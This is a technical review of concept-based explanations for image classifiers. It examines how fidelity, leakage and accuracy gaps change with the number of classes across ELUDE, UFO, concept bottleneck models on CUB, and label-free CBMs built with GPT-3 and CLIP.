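Ramaswamy and colleagues take the remainder's higher rank at 365 classes as another sign of the model's complexity, but it is weak evidence about concepts. A linear classifier generally needs more independent directions to separate 365 classes than 16, so the remainder's rank would probably have grown even if the concepts had explained the same share of predictions in both cases.

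Their rule for choosing the rank also has a problem. They find the smallest rank at which unnamed features alone can imitate the network, then subtract the number of concepts already in use. For 16 classes this gives 32 − 29 = 3. But a linear formula with 16 outputs can't have a rank above 16, so 32 features can't be strictly necessary. The 32 presumably reflects how well training worked at each rank. They chose their final rank of 8 from the curve of fidelity against rank, so it doesn't depend on the rule.

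The images with the highest and lowest values on each unnamed feature give some indication of what it responds to. At ranks 1 and 2, these images had no recognisable theme. At rank 4, one feature was highest for castle-like buildings and another was lowest for people eating. At rank 8, some features corresponded to shop windows and golf courses. With 365 classes, one feature of a rank-4 remainder was lowest for collections of objects, but several others still mixed unrelated things.

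Some of these themes could become new concepts. "Shop window" would be a good one because it describes something visible that helps to identify a shop. Other themes are just classes under another name. For the group of indoor cultural scenes, the images with the highest remainder scores were mostly galleries. Saying that a picture is an indoor cultural scene because it is a gallery doesn't explain how the network recognised the gallery.

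Heat maps showing which image regions contribute to the remainder often highlighted the edges of the picture instead of the objects in the centre. Their average overlap with the labelled objects was 6.5%, against 8.8% for the whole network. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the remainder relying more on unlabelled surroundings. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against concluding from a low-rank remainder that the named concepts are sufficient, because the few features in it may be essential to the prediction.

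### An earlier decomposition of the same kind of classifier

For the 365-class model, ELUDE uses 660 concepts so that its explanations are comparable with those of an earlier method. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, work directly on the weights in a network's last layer. Each class k has a list of weights wₖ, which is a direction in the space of the network's features. They train a detector for each concept c, which gives the concept a direction q꜀ in the same space, and then write

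wₖ = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r.

The procedure adds one concept at a time, always the one that leaves the smallest residual r. It allows only positive coefficients s because people find "has a hedge" easier to understand than "lacks a sofa". Multiplying both sides by an image's features splits the class score into a contribution from each concept and one from the residual. For one photograph of a topiary garden, hedge contributed 21%, palm 8%, tail 7% and sheep 5% (some topiary is shaped like animals), while the residual contributed 46%.

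Zhou and colleagues found a mean residual of 65.9% for a ResNet50 that classifies scenes, so the 660 concepts left most of the network's behaviour unexplained. *ELUDE* mistakenly cites 65.9% as the share explained, which is actually about 34%. Ramaswamy and colleagues use the mistaken figure to put their own 16-class ceiling of 78.0% in context. Even the correct figure isn't comparable with a fidelity, because it measures a share of the network's internal weighting, not of its predictions. Zhou and colleagues also didn't calculate the residual for different numbers of classes.

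They anticipated that even a vast dictionary of concepts might not bring the residual close to zero, because a network may use visual features that correspond to no natural human concept.

### What else changed between the levels

The step from 2 to 16 classes is easier to interpret than the step from 16 to 365, because the probe images and the 112 concepts stay the same. But splitting indoor and outdoor scenes into smaller groups also makes the classes more similar, since a workplace is harder to tell apart from a shop than from a forest. We therefore can't tell whether the explanations weaken because there are more classes or because the classes are more alike.

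ADE20k is also unbalanced, which matters more with 16 classes than with 2. An L1 penalty applies equally to every weight, but a weight improves the fit in proportion to the number of images it helps with. A weight that helps only a rare class therefore often adds more to the penalty than it improves the fit. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that imbalance may explain why fidelity varies so much between groups.

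The unbalanced images contain enough examples to learn most of the network's predictions, since both the layer that set the 78.0% ceiling and the rank-8 remainder that brought fidelity above 75% were trained on them. Imbalance alone therefore doesn't explain why the concepts reach only 46.2%. Combined with a strong L1 penalty, which didn't apply to the remainder, it might explain part of the gap.

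Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by judgement, plotting fidelity against the number of non-zero weights and picking the point where the curve changed slope. The penalty they chose for 16 classes was ten times as strong, relative to the fit, as the one for 365. The 46.2% is therefore the fidelity of a deliberately short formula, and the same 112 concepts might reproduce more predictions with a weaker penalty. Explanation would still be a problem, because a formula that needs many more weights is harder to read.

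The 78.0% ceiling measures how well a new linear layer can learn to reproduce the network's predictions from about 12,000 probe images. It is not a limit on what the network's features contain, because the network's own last layer already computes all of its predictions from those features. The ceiling is a fair comparison for the concept formula, which is fitted to the same images, but a larger or better-matched probe dataset could change both numbers. Ramaswamy and colleagues found in separate work that explanations in general depend on the probe dataset.

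We can learn much less from the step from 16 to 365 classes, because the concept list also grows from 112 to 660, the penalty becomes weaker, and the fidelity of the concepts alone is shown only as a point on a graph. Without a ceiling for fidelity, we can't calculate what share of the reachable predictions the concepts recover.

The results at 16 and 365 classes can be roughly compared by the share of classes that the formula never produced. That share was 44% for the 16 groups (7 of 16) and 38% for the frequently predicted scenes at the finest level (46 of 121). By this measure, the explanation didn't get worse between 16 and 365 classes, but the comparison favours the finest level. The formula had nearly six times as many concepts to draw on there, and the 38% leaves out the 244 scenes that the network predicted 25 times or fewer. The published figures support a sharp decline from 2 to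 16 classes but don't establish how the decline continues after that.

Fidelity may also be the wrong measure, because an explanation can reproduce the predicted class and still be wrong about nearly everything else. Kumar and Ahuja (2026) show this in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They treated the last layer of a network that classifies photographs of objects as a perfect explanation, with a direction and an importance for each class. Then they replaced the importances with random numbers. The damaged explanation still reproduced 97.5% of the predicted classes, but the correlation between its ranking of all the classes and the network's fell from 1 to 0.13.

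ELUDE's fidelity measures only whether the explanation predicts the network's top class. An explanation of why the network chose "bedroom" over "hotel room" must also get the runner-up right, so even the 95.7% and 46.2% may overstate how well the concepts account for such choices.

### The same three levels with a fixed budget of concepts

In *UFO*, Ramaswamy and colleagues returned to Places365 and ADE20k with a method that can match either the network's top class or all its class scores. It learns one function that turns the network's features into concept scores and another that turns concept scores into class scores. Both are linear, and they minimise

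λ₁ × (mismatch with the network's output) + λ₂ × (mismatch with the concept labels).

The mismatch with the network is a squared distance when the goal is to match all the scores, and the cross-entropy when the goal is to match only the top class, as in ELUDE. In the version with yes-or-no concepts, the annotators' labels replace the concept scores.

ELUDE's penalty keeps each class's list of concepts short, but different classes can use different concepts, so the total may be large. UFO instead sets a budget for the whole explanation and removes a concept from every class at once. The budget, based on earlier studies of how many concepts people can reason with, was 16 concepts for 2 classes and 32 for both 16 and 365 classes.

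At the finest level, UFO explains only the 20 most common scenes in the probe dataset, to keep the computation manageable. The table shows the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's, so lower values are better.

| Explanation matches | Concept scores | 2 classes | 16 classes | 20 of the 365 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All class scores | Yes or no | 4.20 | 2.95 | 4.12 |
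| All class scores | Real numbers | 0.93 | 1.26 | 2.20 |
| Top class only | Yes or no | 7.13 | 12.59 | 60.43 |
| Top class only | Real numbers | 15.08 | 9.81 | 23.80 |

The distance rises steadily in only two of the four rows. With yes-or-no concepts and all the class scores, arguably the most useful combination for a reader, it is slightly lower for 20 scenes than for 2 classes.

These distances are a poor measure of decline, though. Most are far above 1.41, the largest possible distance between two lists of probabilities, so they must be distances between raw scores, whose scale can differ between networks. They also grow with the number of outputs. If the error on each class score stays the same, going from 2 outputs to 20 multiplies the distance by about 3.2. And an explanation fitted only to match the network's top class need not match the scale of the network's scores. Adding 10 to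 every class score changes none of the explanation's predictions but moves it further from the network. The jump to 60.43 may therefore have little to do with how many predictions the explanation gets right.

Between the 16 groups and the 20 scenes, the number of classes hardly changes and the budget stays at 32, but the classes become much more specific. The 20 scenes include bedroom, bedchamber, hotel room and youth hostel, as well as living room, television room and waiting room. All four distances rise, and a lack of examples is an unlikely cause because the 20 scenes are the most common ones. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the similarity of the classes rather than their number. But the networks behind the two columns have different last layers, and the differences in scale could produce the same pattern.

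The most important concepts also differ between UFO's explanations. With yes-or-no concepts, the three concepts with the largest weights for "bedroom" were bed, building (negative) and pillow when the explanation had to match all the class scores. When it had to match only the top class, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. Across all pairs of settings, the two lists of the ten most important concepts for a class typically shared only one concept when the classes were 16 groups or 20 scenes, and two when they were indoor and outdoor. So even when an explanation imitates the network fairly well, other concepts might do so too, and the network may not use the ones in the explanation.

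### Whether anyone has varied the number of classes alone

No one appears to have replicated ELUDE's comparison, or to have varied the number of classes while keeping the concepts, the probe images and the similarity of the classes fixed. ELUDE also reports results on 200 bird species, where concepts reproduced less than 30% of predictions, but those results come from different images and concepts.

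Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could draw random sets of 2, 16 and 100 scenes from Places365, use the same number of probe images per scene, give every formula the same concepts, and report a ceiling for each set. Repeating this with sets of similar scenes would separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the number of classes. Cao and colleagues did something close to the random-set version with ImageNet, but they measured the accuracy of black-box models.

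*Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (2023) reports a related pattern in text classifiers, where the best number of concepts tends to rise with the number of classes in a dataset. For news articles in four classes, five concepts had the greatest effect on predictions, but ten reproduced the predictions better. With 50 or 100 concepts, the method failed to learn. This pattern is an observation across datasets, not the result of a controlled test.

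Newer work on images shows that other differences between datasets can easily outweigh the number of classes. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) build a concept bottleneck model by adding concepts one at a time, choosing each to reduce disagreement with a black-box model. They then count how many concepts the model needs to reach 90% of its own full accuracy. Datasets of ten everyday classes, ten dog breeds, and a mixture of 20 animals and machines each needed 27 or fewer. A dataset of 15 types of machine needed more than the mixture of 20. A dataset with only seven classes, all skin lesions, needed the most, at 135, and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and to a black-box model that performed poorly on them.

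## Two hundred bird species and 112 concepts

*ELUDE* reports its lowest fidelity figures on Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that is the standard image test for concept bottleneck models. Many of the species are closely related and share most of their visible features, so nearly every class closely resembles others. CUB also has unusually detailed labels. For each photograph, one worker on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk marked 312 attributes, such as "black wing" or "hooked bill", as present or absent, and rated the certainty of each answer from 1 (not observable) to 4 (definite).

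### How 312 attributes became 112

Most CBM research on CUB uses a shorter list that Koh and colleagues made because they found the original labels too noisy to train on. Each label came from a single person who wasn't a bird expert, and some of the options overlap, so one worker might call a belly red and another rufous (reddish-brown).

To clean the labels, they first took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs have the label "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label, and otherwise none does. They then removed every attribute that was present in fewer than ten species after the vote, which left 112 concepts in 28 groups, such as wing colour and bill shape.

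The voted labels are class-level, meaning that all photographs of a species share them, while the original labels are instance-level, meaning that each photograph has its own. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the vote ignores differences in sex and age within a species, as well as parts hidden in a photograph. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) confirms that voting improves overall performance but warns that it can make a model less fair.

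Voting can also delete a feature that almost everyone saw. Suppose 45% of the workers call a species' belly red and another 45% call it rufous. Neither label passes 50%, so this noise in the labels leaves the species with neither concept, although 90% of the workers saw a reddish belly.

### What the filter removes

We need attributes that only a few species have, like the dark breast spot on one of the two sparrows, to tell a bird from its closest relative. The ten-species threshold removes all of them. Koh and colleagues set the threshold because a network can't learn a concept from too few positive examples. With the usual split of the data, each species has about 24 training photographs, so an attribute unique to one species would appear in about 24 of 4,796.

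If those attributes were kept, any that only one species has would also get exactly the same class-level labels as the species itself. Nothing in the training data would then distinguish "has a dark breast spot" from "is this species of sparrow", and the network could learn either.

There is little evidence on how much harm the filter does. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that each species still has its own profile of the 112 concepts. But two profiles can differ on only one concept, so a single mistake can make one species look like the other. Espinosa Zarlenga also trained models on all 312 attributes, but did so to test a training method. No one seems to have tested whether the extra 200 help with look-alike species.

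In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four unnamed features to the concepts, and some of these features responded most strongly to a single species, such as a roadrunner, the scissor-tailed flycatcher or the rock wren. The formula made of named concepts had never predicted any of those species correctly. A scissor-tailed flycatcher is easy to recognise by its very long forked tail, so this failure suggests that the labels miss a distinctive trait. The failure could also result from having few photographs of each species.

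### Recognising the species first

A CBM is supposed to find the concepts in the image and work out the class from them. Class-level labels let it do the reverse. Let T be the table of 200 species and their 112 voted labels, and let s(x) be a guess at the species based on anything in the image. The model can then compute

g(x) = T[s(x)] and f(g(x)) = s(x).

The first part recognises the species and outputs its row of the table. The second part finds the species with that row, which is always possible because no two rows are the same. If the first part always recognises the species correctly, both concept accuracy and species accuracy are 100%, even if the model never checks for a black wing. Rounding the scores to yes or no doesn't prevent this, because the rows already consist of zeros and ones.

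The usual definition of leakage doesn't catch it either, because the true labels already reveal the class completely and the scores can't reveal more.

Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, looked for signs that models do this. They first compared the two kinds of labels, which agree on about 82% of image–concept pairs, so a photograph's own labels differ from its species' profile on an average of about 20 of the 112 concepts. Keeping only the labels that workers were most certain of raises agreement to just 84% and discards almost half the pairs. In 64–65% of the conflicts, the worker saw a concept that the vote had marked absent. In the rest, the profile includes a concept that the worker didn't see, often because the part was hidden.

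Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that reported only what is visible would therefore score about 82% against the class-level labels. Koh and colleagues' CBMs score about 97%. If Saralajew and colleagues are right, much of the difference must come from the CBMs predicting what is typical of the species.

But this assumes that the individual workers were right. If the vote was right whenever a worker reported seeing a concept that the vote marked absent, an accurate observer would agree with the class-level labels about 94% of the time. That is much closer to what CBMs achieve, so high concept accuracy alone is weak evidence of a lookup.

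An ordinary CBM trained on class-level labels scored 94.6% on those labels and 81.1% on the instance-level ones. Recognising each species and copying out its class-level labels would score about 82% on the instance-level labels. The model's concept predictions therefore show no sign of capturing more about the individual photograph than the species' profile does.

*SUB* (2025) tests this more directly with synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute replaces another that is normal for the species. People identified the new attribute correctly 94.0% of the time. Every CBM tested did so less than 50% of the time, as we would expect if the models mostly predict the usual attributes of the species they recognise. Some models may also tend to predict "absent". One detected only 11.2% of the new attributes but correctly marked 91.6% of the removed ones as absent. The pictures also differ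 from the photographs the models were trained on.

An older experiment suggests that the models don't rely entirely on recognising the species. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that in training each species always appeared against one kind of background, such as a forest path. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A standard network got the species wrong 63% of the time, while the CBMs got it wrong 48–50% of the time. Each concept applies to species on many different backgrounds, so the background is less useful for predicting a concept than for predicting a species. The concept labels therefore influence which parts of the image a model uses.

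### What the true concepts can do alone

Saralajew and colleagues measured how much the concepts reveal about the species by training classifiers on the instance-level labels, without the photographs. The best one, a small neural network, identified the correct species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time, while CBMs are far more accurate than the network on the same birds.

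The choice of classifier made only a modest difference. When Saralajew and colleagues masked the labels that workers had marked "not observable", a linear classifier reached 32.5% and decision trees 36.0%. Keeping only the most certain labels lowered the best result to 25.3%, so the uncertain labels evidently contain useful information.

CBM accuracy on CUB varies a lot with the set-up. Koh and colleagues' models reached 76–80%, under a ceiling of 82.5% from a standard network. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports 64–76% for seven existing kinds of CBM, under a ceiling of 91.9%. The gap to the ceiling ranges from 2 to 28 points with the same species and concepts, so we can't use a single gap from CUB to measure how much having 200 classes lowers accuracy.

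In the same experiments by Galliamov and colleagues, the seven kinds of CBM came within 1 to 6 points of the ceiling on a dataset of 50 kinds of animals with 85 attributes. This fits the claim that concepts do worse with more classes, but the animals are also much easier to tell apart than the birds.

*ELUDE* provides an independent check on the 37.5%. Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted formulas made of concepts to the predictions of two networks, and the formulas reproduced 29.4% of the predictions of a jointly trained CBM and 26.6% of those of an ordinary ResNet18. The researchers must have used instance-level labels, because class-level labels would let a formula identify the true species every time and so match the CBM whenever the CBM was right.

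Both figures are a little below the linear classifier's 32.5%, although they measure fidelity instead of accuracy. *ELUDE* also had less data to fit, with about 17 photographs per species, and its L1 penalty limits how many concepts a formula can use.

Unnamed features raised fidelity above 80% for both networks, so both ceilings must be at least that high. The concepts therefore recover at most 37% of the ceiling for the CBM and 33% for the ResNet18, compared with 59% for the 16 groups of scenes.

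The CBM was trained on these concepts, yet its advantage over the ordinary network is only 2.8 points, or about 32 of the 1,159 test photographs. For each species, only about two of the ten concepts with the largest weights in the fitted formula were also among the ten with the largest weights in the CBM's last layer.

For the CBM, the unnamed features were combinations of its own 112 concept scores, and eight of these combinations were enough to pass 80%. The scores therefore contain much information about the species that the workers' yes-or-no labels don't.

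That information may be legitimate. A worker must call a wing black or not black, but a score can express "dark, probably black". A network also learns each concept from thousands of labels, so individual workers' mistakes partly cancel out, and its scores can be more reliable than any one worker's labels. CBMs trained on instance-level labels agreed with the class-level labels 84% of the time, but with the instance-level labels only 80%. This averaging could be the cause, or the models could have learned to recognise species.

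For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a "reference band" rather than a strict limit. A CBM with 70% accuracy hasn't necessarily used information beyond its concepts, but the labels alone can't account for its accuracy.

### Information outside the displayed scores

One place where extra information can travel is the internal representation of a concept. *Concept Embedding Models* (2022) introduced a kind of model, the CEM, that represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single score. For concept i, the model computes two lists from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", and mixes them according to the probability pᵢ that the concept is present:

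ĉᵢ = pᵢ·cᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ)·cᵢ⁻(x).

The user sees 112 probabilities, but if each concept has a list of 16 numbers, the part of the model that predicts the species receives 1,792 numbers. A user can still correct a concept by setting its probability pᵢ to 0 or 1, and training includes random corrections of this kind so that the model learns to respond to them.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found that models generally use such spare capacity to store extra information about the class. This leakage decreased when training put more weight on the concept labels.

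Saralajew and colleagues measured how much of a model's accuracy can be recovered from the scores a user sees. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the species from the finished scores and are unrelated to probe datasets.

| Model and training labels | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
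| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM, instance-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| CBM, instance-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |

With instance-level labels, the CEM loses 15 points of accuracy when the probe uses only its scores. A probe on its internal lists recovers the full accuracy, so the missing information is in those lists. With class-level labels, the CEM loses 7 points, but some of that loss probably comes from the probe, because an ordinary CBM loses almost 4 points even though it has no hidden channel.

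Rounding makes almost no difference to the models trained on class-level labels, so their information about the species is in the pattern of yes and no answers, as it would be if they looked up the species' row. With instance-level labels, rounding reduces the CEM to 38.8%, close to what the workers' labels support, but the CBM stays at 52.1%.

### Smaller and smaller patches

The concept scores can also depend on the wrong part of the image. A typical network can use the whole image to score each concept, so its score for "yellow wing" may depend on the bill. To see how much this matters, Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets, in which each internal feature depends on only a small square patch of the image.

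Their model compares every patch with a learned direction for each concept and keeps the best match as the concept's score:

sᵢ(x) = maximum over patches of cos(patch vector for concept i, direction of concept i).

They trained the model on class-level concept labels only, with no penalty for getting the species wrong, and then fitted a linear probe to its scores. The table also gives the AUC, the probability that a photograph with a concept scores higher for that concept than a photograph without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

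| What each score can depend on | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image (ResNet50) | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| A patch of 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| A patch of 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| A patch of 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |

The images are 224 pixels on each side, so the largest patch covers about 2% of the picture. Limiting the scores to patches of this size lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only 5. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ordinary concept scores comes from outside a small patch.

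Some of the lost information was legitimate, though. A small patch can't show the shape of a bird or the pattern of a whole wing, and the falling AUC shows that the models also became worse at detecting the concepts. BagNets differ from a ResNet50 in other ways too, as Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge.

They also note that 42.8% is close to the 37.5% from the workers' labels, but we can conclude little from this because the same model reached only 25.2% when trained on instance-level labels, and they don't give the width of the reference band. By their own argument, a concept accuracy of 90.4% against class-level labels would still be too high for a model that predicts only visible concepts.

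Training on species labels as well as concept labels had a clearer effect. With 33-pixel patches, the probe's accuracy in identifying species from the concept scores rose from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

### The head as a stand-in

The best-matching patch can still be in the wrong place. Each score can be traced to an exact part of the picture, and CUB records where 15 body parts are. Saralajew and colleagues used this to check how often the best-matching patch was within about 34 pixels of the right part.

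| Part the concept describes | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model often used the head to predict concepts about the body, wings and tail. This makes sense because a species' head predicts all its labels. A photograph that shows only the head of a yellow-bellied species is still labeled "yellow belly", so during training the head can be a more reliable sign of that concept than the belly is. Instance-level labels weaken this shortcut because they vary with what the worker saw. They didn't help much with tails and legs, which are small and often hidden.

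*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had already shown examples of this problem in ordinary CBMs. Its heat maps of the pixels that influenced each score showed that the scores for concepts such as wing pattern depended on the whole bird.

Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, to see whether the concept's score would fall. In the patch model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, the average drop was 0.44, compared with about 0.08 for blurring a random area. But the drop was much larger for head concepts (0.76) than for concepts describing other parts (0.14).

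The CEM's scores, which run from 0 to 1, barely changed. Blurring the relevant body part lowered them by 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered them by 0.017. Blurring an unrelated body part had nearly the same effect as blurring the relevant one. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user would often see a different prediction next to almost the same list of concepts.

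The drop may be small partly because a probability near 1 can stay there even when the evidence for it becomes considerably weaker. The displayed scores still don't show the user why the prediction changed.

### Whether the extra information is a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga tested his defence of leakage on an incomplete version of CUB that kept a random quarter of the 28 concept groups, or 22 concepts in all. An independently trained CBM, which has very little leakage, identified the species correctly in 47.6% of images. A hybrid model with the same 22 concepts and 500 unnamed features reached 73.3%. The two models predicted the concepts almost equally well.

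Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. The first is that the unnamed part of the representation, R, supplies what the concepts C lack for predicting the species Y from the image X:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).

The second is that the information about each concept stays in the part of the representation that a user changes when correcting that concept. Otherwise, the old information could remain elsewhere after a correction.

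Hybrid models don't automatically respond to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore added a training penalty for naming the wrong species after true labels replace all the concept scores. With this penalty, corrections improved the hybrid model's accuracy. On average, 4.3 of the five features with the largest weights for each species were also in the independent CBM's top five, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

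This is good evidence that a model can use additional information without ignoring its concepts. But the 26 points it gained came from unnamed features. The labels were also class-level, so a good concept score doesn't show that the model used the right part of the bird.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that leakage can be useful, but they object when researchers credit the concepts for a model's accuracy before finding out where it comes from. A birdwatcher who only wants the right species may prefer the hybrid model, but the concepts often won't explain why it chose one sparrow over another.

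Measured leakage on CUB also depends on which concept labels we treat as true. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares how well predicted and true concepts identify the class, starting with the concepts least related to it. Any advantage for the predicted concepts counts as leakage. With all 112 class-level labels, the true concepts already identify every species, so the predicted concepts can't have an advantage, but the same model could show a large one with instance-level labels.

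### Missing concepts or noisy labels

Class-level and instance-level labels use the same list of concepts. With class-level labels, the concepts identify every species, but with instance-level labels the best classifier reaches 37.5%. The difference must come from having few examples to learn from and from photographs whose labels differ from the species' profile (through workers' mistakes, hidden parts and real variation between birds), not from concepts missing from the list. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) accordingly classes CUB as complete with the majority vote and incomplete without it.

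Removing concepts also lowers accuracy when the labels are class-level. The independent CBM with 22 concepts reached 47.6%, while comparable models with all 112 concepts reached 64% in Galliamov and colleagues' experiments and 76% in Koh and colleagues'. The networks and training differ, so the effect of the missing concepts is uncertain but probably substantial.

The two causes also make each other worse. If the 112 concepts split the species at random, the nearest profile would almost always be the right one, even if each label independently had an 18% chance of differing from the species' profile. This much noise is harmful on CUB only because similar species have similar profiles, or because label errors tend to occur together, as when a branch hides most of the bird.

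A finer-grained concept can help even when two species already differ on another concept, because it gives the classifier another way to tell them apart if one label is wrong. Better labels would also help by making the existing differences more reliable. To find out which matters more, several bird experts could relabel the same photographs, first with the 112 concepts and then with the concepts that the filter removed.

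## Generated concept lists from ten classes to a thousand

Labelling the birds in CUB by hand took about 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements. ImageNet has 1.28 million training photographs, and one CBM for it uses 4,505 concepts, so labelling it the same way would take nearly 6 billion. Researchers avoided this by having other models write the concepts and score the images.

A large language model such as GPT-3 can list the visible features of a scuba diver or a snowy mountain. A vision-language model such as CLIP, trained on captioned photographs, turns images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the text fits the image. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "a hooked bill" therefore gives a rough concept score without labelled examples.

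### Making a concept list without labels

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) combined the two kinds of model to turn a trained image network into a CBM.

The first step is to ask GPT-3 for each class's most important features, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers include "a wet suit" and "flippers". Pooling the answers for all classes gives a long, untidy list.

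Five filters then shorten the list by deleting phrases longer than 30 characters, near-synonyms of a class name, near-duplicates of another concept, concepts that CLIP never scores highly on the training images, and concepts whose CLIP scores the network can't learn to imitate. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the filters cut one list from 177 concepts to 142. They removed "a cat" and "cars", as intended, but also "legs" and "a wheel", which surely appear in pictures of horses and trucks. The last two filters test only whether CLIP and the network respond to a phrase, which doesn't establish whether the feature is in the images.

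The next step is to learn the concept scores W꜀·f(x), where f(x) is the list of features the network computes for image x. Training adjusts W꜀ so that each concept's score rises and falls with CLIP's score for that phrase across the training images. CLIP's scores replace human annotations, so CLIP's mistakes become part of the training labels.

Finally, a linear layer predicts the class with the highest value of

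W_F·W꜀·f(x) + b.

A penalty on W_F leaves each class with an average of 25 to 35 non-zero weights. Later work calls this average the number of effective concepts (NEC). On ImageNet, the resulting formula distinguishes oranges from lemons sensibly. "Citrus fruit" counts towards both, orange colours count towards oranges, and yellow colours and limes count towards lemons.

*Language in a Bottle* (Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues, 2022) introduces a variant called LaBo that selects concepts separately for each class. GPT-3 writes 500 sentences about the class, and a second language model splits them into short phrases. A selection procedure then keeps 50 varied phrases that CLIP associates with few other classes. CLIP's scores go directly into the final linear layer.

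The generated phrases contain real information about the classes. With one training image per class, LaBo was on average 11.7 percentage points more accurate across 11 datasets than a linear classifier trained directly on CLIP's image features. With all the training images, it was 1.7 points less accurate.

### The gap on five datasets

The table compares both methods with black-box models. The last column shows the accuracy of CBM-Suite, a method Tapli and colleagues published in 2026. For each dataset, it uses the best combination of image encoder and vision-language model they found.

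| Dataset | Classes | Concepts, label-free CBM | Black-box accuracy | Label-free CBM accuracy | Gap in points | LaBo's gap in points | CBM-Suite accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 88.8% | 86.4% | 2.4 | 0.4 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 70.1% | 65.1% | 5.0 | 1.4 | 92.5% |
| CUB | 200 | 211 | 76.7% | 74.3% | 2.4 | 2.6 | 86.7% |
| Places365 | 365 | 2,202 | 48.6% | 43.7% | 4.9 | not tested | 54.6% |
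| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 76.1% | 72.0% | 4.2 | −0.1 | 81.6% |

The gap doesn't rise steadily with the number of classes. For the label-free CBM, it is the same for 200 bird species as for ten everyday classes, and smaller for 1,000 classes than for 100. (LaBo's gaps are relative to its own black-box model, which uses a stronger encoder.)

LaBo's results allow a better comparison because Yang and colleagues used the same encoder for all 11 datasets. The largest gaps were 4.4 points for 47 kinds of texture and 3.8 points for 45 kinds of satellite photograph. The rank correlation between the number of classes and the gap is about −0.3, which is too weak to mean much with so few datasets.

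Similarity between classes explains some of the differences. Among the datasets with about 100 classes, the gap is 2.6 points for aircraft models, many of which look alike, and between 0.6 and 1.4 points for dishes of food, human actions and the everyday classes of CIFAR-100. But it is only 0.1 points for 102 kinds of flower. CLIP's features separate the flowers almost perfectly, even though they may look similar to people, with a black-box accuracy of 99.5% compared with 64.0% for aircraft. So the gap may depend on how similar the classes are in the encoder's features.

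The fairest comparison between few and many classes is CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, because the image size, number of training images and encoder are the same for both. Here the gap does grow, from 2.4 to 5.0 points for the label-free CBM and from 0.4 to 1.4 for LaBo. However, CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, and more of its classes resemble each other.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* adds some evidence from the same two datasets, using yes-or-no concepts labelled by CLIP. Its model was 71.5% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 40.0% on CIFAR-100. Without knowing the highest achievable accuracy on either dataset, we can't rule out that the drop just reflects a harder task. But the paper also reports accuracy as the model's concept predictions were replaced with CLIP's labels, one at a time, starting with the most uncertain predictions. Accuracy averaged over these corrections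 was 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 51.0% on CIFAR-100, although the concept list for CIFAR-100 was six times as long. This suggests that the labels are less adequate for 100 classes, though CLIP's errors on such small images may contribute.

The label-free CBM's gap shrinks from 4.9 points on Places365 to 4.2 on ImageNet, even though ImageNet has almost three times as many classes. Both models use a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, so its features already suited ImageNet's classes. The CUB model had a similar advantage because its network had been trained on the same bird species.

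The choice of models can matter more than any of these differences. Tapli and colleagues tested several combinations of models on ImageNet100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, using the same concept list each time. With a ResNet-50, the gap was 5.7 points when the vision-language model SAIL scored the concepts and 1.2 points when another, SigLIP, did. With SigLIP and a stronger image encoder, the gap was 0.4 points.

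Stronger encoders probably also explain much of the improvement in the table's last column. We can't tell whether the gaps have narrowed on those datasets, because the comparison doesn't include black-box accuracies for the same encoders. For CUB, it's unclear which encoder was used, since the paper and its supplement name different ones.

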